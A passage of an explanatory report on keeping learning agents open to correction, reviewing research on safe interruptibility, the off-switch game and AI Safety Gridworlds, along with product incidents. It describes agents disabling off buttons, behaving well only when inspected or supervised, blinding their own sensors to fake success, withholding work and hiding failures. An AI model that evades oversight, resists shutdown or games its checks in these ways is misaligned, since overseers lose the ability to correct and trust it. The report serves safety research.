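In another test, the agent could choose a real task or a simulated one, and in both it could either complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Before the agent could act in the real task, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulated one and forced the agent to abort if the policy would exploit the flaw there. The agent received a reward of 2 for completing the real task, 3 for exploiting its flaw and −3 for aborting. In the simulated task, it received 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. Ten per cent of the time, the agent got the task it hadn't chosen.

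Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task with policies that would exploit the flaw in both the simulation and reality. They were caught and averaged −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa avoided the inspection by choosing the simulated task, where it exploited the flaw for an average of 0.6. Evolution strategies learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, averaging 2.7. An agent that always completed the real task honestly would earn 1.8. Each algorithm produced the same result in all 100 of its training runs, although evolution strategies needed far more data. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

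None of these agents could see, when choosing an action, whether the supervisor would change it. An agent can therefore learn to avoid overrides without detecting them as they happen. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the model's diagram to make it clearer that the agents lacked this information.

#### What this means for real training logs

Q-learning's protection is easily lost because it depends on crediting the outcome to the action carried out. The wheelchair log in the first section has one column for the policy's command and another for the command carried out. If the engineer trains on the first column, the override looks like a property of the world, as if "straight" sometimes made the chair turn left. Q-learning then takes overrides into account like any other obstacle. Langlois and Everitt point out that this would stop the agent drinking the whisky, but the same reasoning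 could lead it to disable the off switch.

An intervention penalty such as RLIF's also removes the protection, because it teaches even an algorithm built on Q-learning to avoid takeovers, as RLIF's designers intend.

The analysis also leaves out policy gradient methods such as the one Cursor uses for Tab. In a small extra experiment, the basic version of that method behaved differently from all the others, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work. An engineer who trains a language model on users' reactions therefore can't assume the model will ignore them the way Q-learning ignores overrides.

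### Do users expose it?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users need their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true, but agents avoid corrections precisely where the reward doesn't capture what users want, so the argument depends on how quickly users notice the cheating.

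Users are most likely to notice avoidance when the agent withholds work, which has also happened in a product. Programmers notice when an agent answers every request with a question, just as anyone would notice the simulated lunar lander that avoided being stopped by never approaching the ground. But the agent learns from their annoyance only if it affects the reward. Composer's users were presumably unhappy about the missing edits, but the decline in edits stopped only after Cursor detected it through monitoring and changed the reward function. Broken tool calls are harder for users to recognise, because they occurred on tasks that Composer would probably have failed anyway.

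The argument mostly fails for errors hidden in finished work, because training favours the errors that people don't notice. The evidence for this comes from a laboratory study by Wen and colleagues, not from a product. Some hidden errors surface eventually. A traveller whose assistant invented a booking will find out at the airport, but a company that trains on users' reactions in the first hour will already have rewarded the assistant for inventing it.

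User feedback both missed and helped expose the problem with the GPT-4o update. Before the release, users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, so OpenAI overruled a few expert testers who felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, partly from users' feedback, and began withdrawing it on Monday. Within days, people had exposed a change that affected everyone, but they would be much less likely to expose one aimed at 2% of users, because those users would give good ratings and nobody else would see anything unusual.

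Langlois and Everitt's evidence that agents learn to prevent interventions comes from proofs and toy worlds. They also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool the software filter that was supposed to block its dangerous actions. Operators will notice at once if the stop button does nothing, but they are much less likely to notice an agent that, like empirical Sarsa, steers towards situations where nobody is supervising it, because the button still works whenever they press it.

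## Training methods that keep an agent open to correction

The simplest way to keep an agent from learning to avoid corrections is to finish its training before anyone corrects it. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes an agent in a small grid world that earned 10 points for every step it spent on one square. After training ended, a simulated person began pressing a button that moved the agent away from that square. The agent's total score fell from 9,967 points to 5,655, but it never disabled the button, because it was no longer learning. An agent that learns from corrections while people use it doesn't have this protection, so it needs a training method that gives it no reason to avoid correction.

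### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced the idea of safe interruptibility. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the boxes outside more important.

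Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the world. When the operator presses the button in situation $s$, the robot chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\theta\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a\mid s)+(1-\theta)\,\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the policy it follows during interruptions, such as standing still, and $\theta$ is the chance that the button works. A method is safely interruptible if the robot's own policy $\pi$ approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, even as $\theta$ rises to 1.

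Q-learning has this property, as the previous section explained, but only if it keeps trying every action in every situation. It can't do so in situations where the operator always presses the button and the button always works.

So the robot has to ignore the button sometimes. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is enough for the robot to explore with probability $c/\sqrt n$ and ignore the button with probability $c'/\sqrt n$ on its $n$th visit to a situation. Each of the $m$ possible actions then has at least a $cc'/(mn)$ chance of being tried on that visit. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits grows without limit, so the robot keeps trying every action. If $c'$ is 1, the robot ignores one press in ten on the hundredth visit and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. Setting $c'$ to 0.01 makes ignored presses a hundred times rarer, but exploration in that situation becomes rarer by the same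 factor.

Few wheelchair users would accept a stop button that fails on purpose. Riedl and Harrison also object that engineers have to find a workable schedule by experiment. The schedule does cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every opportunity. Real operators interrupt less often, which leaves the agent more room to explore.

Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that a very capable agent doesn't have to resist interruption.

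### The off-switch grid world

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned the problem into a small test. An agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point with every step. A tile on the direct route stops it half the time, and it then stands there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere disables the tile. On the map in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the published code for these tests, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12:

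| Route | Return without an interruption | Return if the tile is set to interrupt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | −100 | −29 |
| Past the button | 38 | 38 | 38 |

An agent that maximises its average reward therefore presses the button. A safely interruptible agent compares 42 with 38 and takes the direct route, as the designers intend.

In the 2017 experiments, A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, took the direct route, but it needed a small change to its code. When the tile stopped the agent, the software replaced its move left with a move up into a wall. The change made Rainbow learn from the move up, just as the wheelchair has to learn from the command carried out. These were small networks on a tiny map, so the results illustrate the theory but are weak evidence of how a modern assistant would behave.

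The test's safety score counts only episodes in which the tile wouldn't stop the agent. An agent that knew in advance when the tile would stop it could press the button only then and still get a perfect score, a loophole described in a comment in the code.

### Repairing the other algorithms

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by making it learn from the action its policy would have chosen without an interruption, like the virtual Sarsa described in the previous section.

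Policy gradient methods are harder to repair. They learn from the rewards that followed an action, and the log of an interrupted run doesn't contain the rewards that would have followed without the interruption. Leike and colleagues write that a simple modification can sometimes make such methods safe, but Orseau and Armstrong don't settle whether this is easy for methods that search directly for a policy.

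Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted runs out of the training data, which seems an obvious remedy, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if a user stops a wheelchair whenever its shortcut past a staircase takes it too close to the edge, the remaining data contain only the occasions when the shortcut went well, so training favours the shortcut.

Riedl and Harrison propose using a simulation to let the agent keep earning reward during an interruption. When the operator presses the interrupt button, the software connects the agent's sensors and controls to a virtual copy of the world while the operator moves the real robot to safety. The copy has to be accurate, because if the task is easier in the simulation, the agent may learn to get itself interrupted. This might work for a warehouse robot, but it is less promising for a coding assistant, because Cursor finds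 that users are much harder to simulate than their computers.

Even a safely interruptible algorithm can fail when several agents learn at once. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. If the cars can detect each other's interruptions, removing certain observations from the training data can restore safe interruptibility. A wheelchair user who hesitates to stop in a crowd has a similar problem, but pedestrians don't signal to the chair when they change their behaviour.

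### What such an agent doesn't learn

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward, so the agent doesn't need interruptions to learn the task. But in most of the cases in this report, the operator's corrections are the main evidence of what the operator wants. Suppose a wheelchair that learns by Q-learning is rewarded only for speed, and its user steers it away from the wall in every corridor. The chair has no incentive to disable the joystick, but it also has none to keep its distance from the wall, so the user has to make the same correction every day.

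The chair does learn from these takeovers, because the data include the user's steering and what happened next. If keeping left is faster, Q-learning will learn that. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the goal as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. But the user's dislike of walls appears only in their interventions, which the algorithm treats as irrelevant to the objective.

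An intervention penalty has the opposite problem. It teaches the chair to keep away from walls by giving it a reason to avoid its user's interventions. RIFT's prior policy influences how an agent avoids interventions, but it doesn't remove that reason.

One possible solution is to train on the content of corrections without penalizing how many there are. In the previous section's example, a coding agent could repair a faulty program, let it stop with an error message, or make it silently skip the problem files. Suppose the user sees the error message and writes a repair. A penalty for each correction would make the error message less attractive than either alternative, including silently skipping the files. Training on a preference pair that ranks the repair above the error message doesn't reward the agent for avoiding the next correction. If the agent had skipped the files and the user hadn't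 noticed, there would be no pair, and the policy wouldn't change.

This removes the direct incentive to hide faults, but hiding can still increase by accident. DPO can lower the probability of both options in a pair, and some of that lost probability may go to skipping files. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the user's repair should help, as it did with edited summaries. If an agent already skips files and nobody notices, the pairs do not discourage it.

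A stop or a bare rejection also doesn't show the agent a better action to learn from. And if the company trains several versions on the content of corrections and then releases the one that users correct least, it restores the incentive to avoid correction, because the version that best hides its faults may be the one released.

### When it pays to wait for the operator

An agent that infers its operator's objective and plans ahead may also resist a stop because it expects the stop to be a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an agent benefits from letting the operator decide. The robot in the paper's model tries to do what is best for the operator but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the operator to allow or stop it.

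Let $U$ be the action's value to the operator, with 0 for switching off, and let $p_{\text{allow}}(U)$ be the probability that the operator allows the action. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains the robot

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{allow}}(U)\,U\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],0\big).$$

Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a folder. Deleting it is worth 10 if the user no longer needs the folder and −10 if they do. A careful user always decides correctly, while a fallible one makes the wrong decision 10% of the time in either case. The agent expects these values:

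| Agent's belief that the user no longer needs the folder | Delete at once | Wait for the careful user | Wait for the fallible user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot is never worse off waiting for the decision of an operator who never errs, and that it is strictly better off waiting whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off. These results hold because the operator's decision depends on $U$, the action's value to the operator. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never be better than both acting immediately and switching itself off.

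With the fallible user, the agent gains from waiting only if it is less than 90% sure. In general, if the agent is right with probability $p$ and the user errs with probability $e$, waiting is worth $10p-10e$ and deleting at once is worth $20p-10$. Waiting is better when $e<1-p$, that is, when the user is wrong less often than the agent.

Acting without asking is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But suppose the coding agent is 99% sure that it should delete the folder, and the true probability is only 60%. It deletes the folder without asking, which is worth 2 on average, whereas waiting for the fallible user would have been worth 5.

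Learning can produce this kind of false certainty. The wheelchair that did not account for its user's phone assigned more than 99.99% probability to the user being relaxed about walls. At that level of certainty, it gains from obeying a stop command only if the user almost never presses stop by mistake. Even when an agent learns correctly, it gains less from waiting as it becomes more certain.

#### Operators who approve too easily

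The effect of operator error also depends on the kind of error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model fallible operators with the two-option case of the exponential formula that Jeon and colleagues later applied to corrections. In this model, operators err less often when more is at stake. An operator who errs 10% of the time when the value at stake is 10 would err about 45% of the time when it is 1.

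In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, however, people rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If a user approves too easily but never blocks a good action, waiting can't be worse than acting at once, because at worst the user allows what the agent would have done, but the gain may be small. If the user in the table catches 13.6% of bad deletions and allows all good ones, an agent that is 60% sure expects about 2.5 from waiting and 2 from deleting at once. If the time a prompt takes is worth more than about 0.5 to the user, the agent does better without asking.

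#### Later replies

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when an operator makes mistakes, a robot that infers what the operator wants can do better than one that follows every order. The last row of the table gives a simple case, in which acting on a sound belief yields 9.8 and leaving the decision to the fallible user yields 8.9. The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the operator cares about, like the vase that the robot arm had no feature for. The paper suggests that robots look for signs of such errors in their models and lean towards obedience.

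*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask but asks so often that it is of little use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the operator communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate what they want. If the operator isn't fully rational, the robot must be uncertain to have any reason to leave its off switch alone. Some uncertainty may still not be enough, as the table shows. The paper's example assumes that the robot and operator start from the same known probabilities, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

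*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the agent's current task. The agent should neither block the command nor trigger it, and should otherwise work normally. With a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. If obeying a stop ranked above the task in this sense, the agent would obey even when it was 99% sure the user was wrong, so it would also obey mistaken stops. And if the stop has the same value whatever the task, the agent has little reason to treat it as information about how to do the task better.

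### Asking before acting and reviewing recordings

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) combines advance approval with later review. Its agent practises in harmless mazes with an ordinary reward but learns about dangers from a person's choices, so interrupting it doesn't take away a reward for the dangerous task.

In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent may pause and propose two actions. The person chooses one, accepts either, or rejects both, in which case the agent proposes two more. After asking $f$ times in the same surroundings, the agent asks again with probability $0.5^f$, so it always asks the first time but only about once in a thousand times after ten questions. If a more cautious setting of 0.99 replaces 0.5, it still asks 90% of the time after ten questions.

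In familiar surroundings, the agent acts on its own and records short clips. The person later compares two clips that begin in the same situation with different actions, $a^{+}$ being the first action of the preferred clip and $a^{-}$ that of the other. Training minimises

$$-\log\frac{\pi(a^{+}\mid s)}{\pi(a^{+}\mid s)+\pi(a^{-}\mid s)}.$$

This provides a fair comparison from the same starting point, which ordinary corrections rarely do. It also covers actions that nobody objected to at the time.

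At first each clip shows a single action, and then the clips get longer so that the person can see what the action leads to. In a two-step clip, the second action comes from the policy that has already learned to choose single actions well, so the comparison tests the first action. The person only needs to recognise a better result, not understand the agent's strategy, and the agent can in time do the task better than the person.

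Frye and Feige report that the method solved grid-world versions of several safety problems, including the problem of agents learning to avoid interruptions. But the "parent" was a program that calculated exactly how good each clip was relative to a safe policy. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study often approved programs that didn't work, and a real operator may similarly prefer a clip in which the agent hides a fault. Longer clips help only if the fault becomes visible before the clip ends.

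The agent must recognise when its surroundings are unfamiliar to know when to ask a question. In the grid worlds, its surroundings were just the four neighbouring squares. A coding agent that judged familiarity in a similarly simple way might fail to ask about a dangerous change to a file it had often edited.

### Scoring work the agent doesn't finish

None of these methods ensures that the agent does the work. An engineer who trains with rewards can score every request, including those the agent declined, postponed or failed to complete. Cursor applied this principle when it repaired Composer by counting broken tool calls as failures.

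The difficulty is to set the right score for withheld work. Suppose good work earns 1, bad work earns −1 and withholding work earns $-w$. An agent with a probability $p$ of doing the work well expects $2p-1$ from an attempt, so it should try if $p$ is above $(1-w)/2$:

| Penalty for withholding work | Lowest chance of success at which an attempt pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 30% |
| 1 | 0% |

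If training penalizes an agent as much for holding back as for doing bad work, the agent scores best by attempting everything, even a database change that it will almost certainly get wrong. The penalty for holding back therefore has to be smaller than the one for bad work, and smaller still where mistakes do lasting damage. Necessary questions should carry no penalty. To identify them, the engineer could have a separate reviewer judge whether the request was ambiguous. The user's reaction is a poor guide, because an impatient user may object to a necessary question.

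The agent also needs a reason to admit failure. Suppose it has failed at a task and can either say so or hide it, and users notice hidden failures 10% of the time. If the penalty is 1 for both admitted failures and hidden ones that are discovered, hiding has an expected penalty of 0.1. Admitting failure becomes the better choice if the developer lowers the penalty for it below 0.1, or raises the penalty for discovered hiding above 10. Random audits help by raising the chance of discovery. But if admitting failure carries almost no penalty, the agent can save effort by giving up early.

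Audits have to be unpredictable. In another of Leike and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile, but it loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens half the time. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, and both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. If the agent couldn't tell, it would lose 15 points on average by crossing, so the shortcut would have to save more than 15 steps to be worthwhile. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason.

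The agent also must not be able to tamper with the evidence of its failures. In the tomato-watering task from AI Safety Gridworlds, the agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered to it. Both algorithms tested learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which made every tomato look watered while the plants dried out. A coding agent could similarly inflate its score if it can edit the tests used to score its work.
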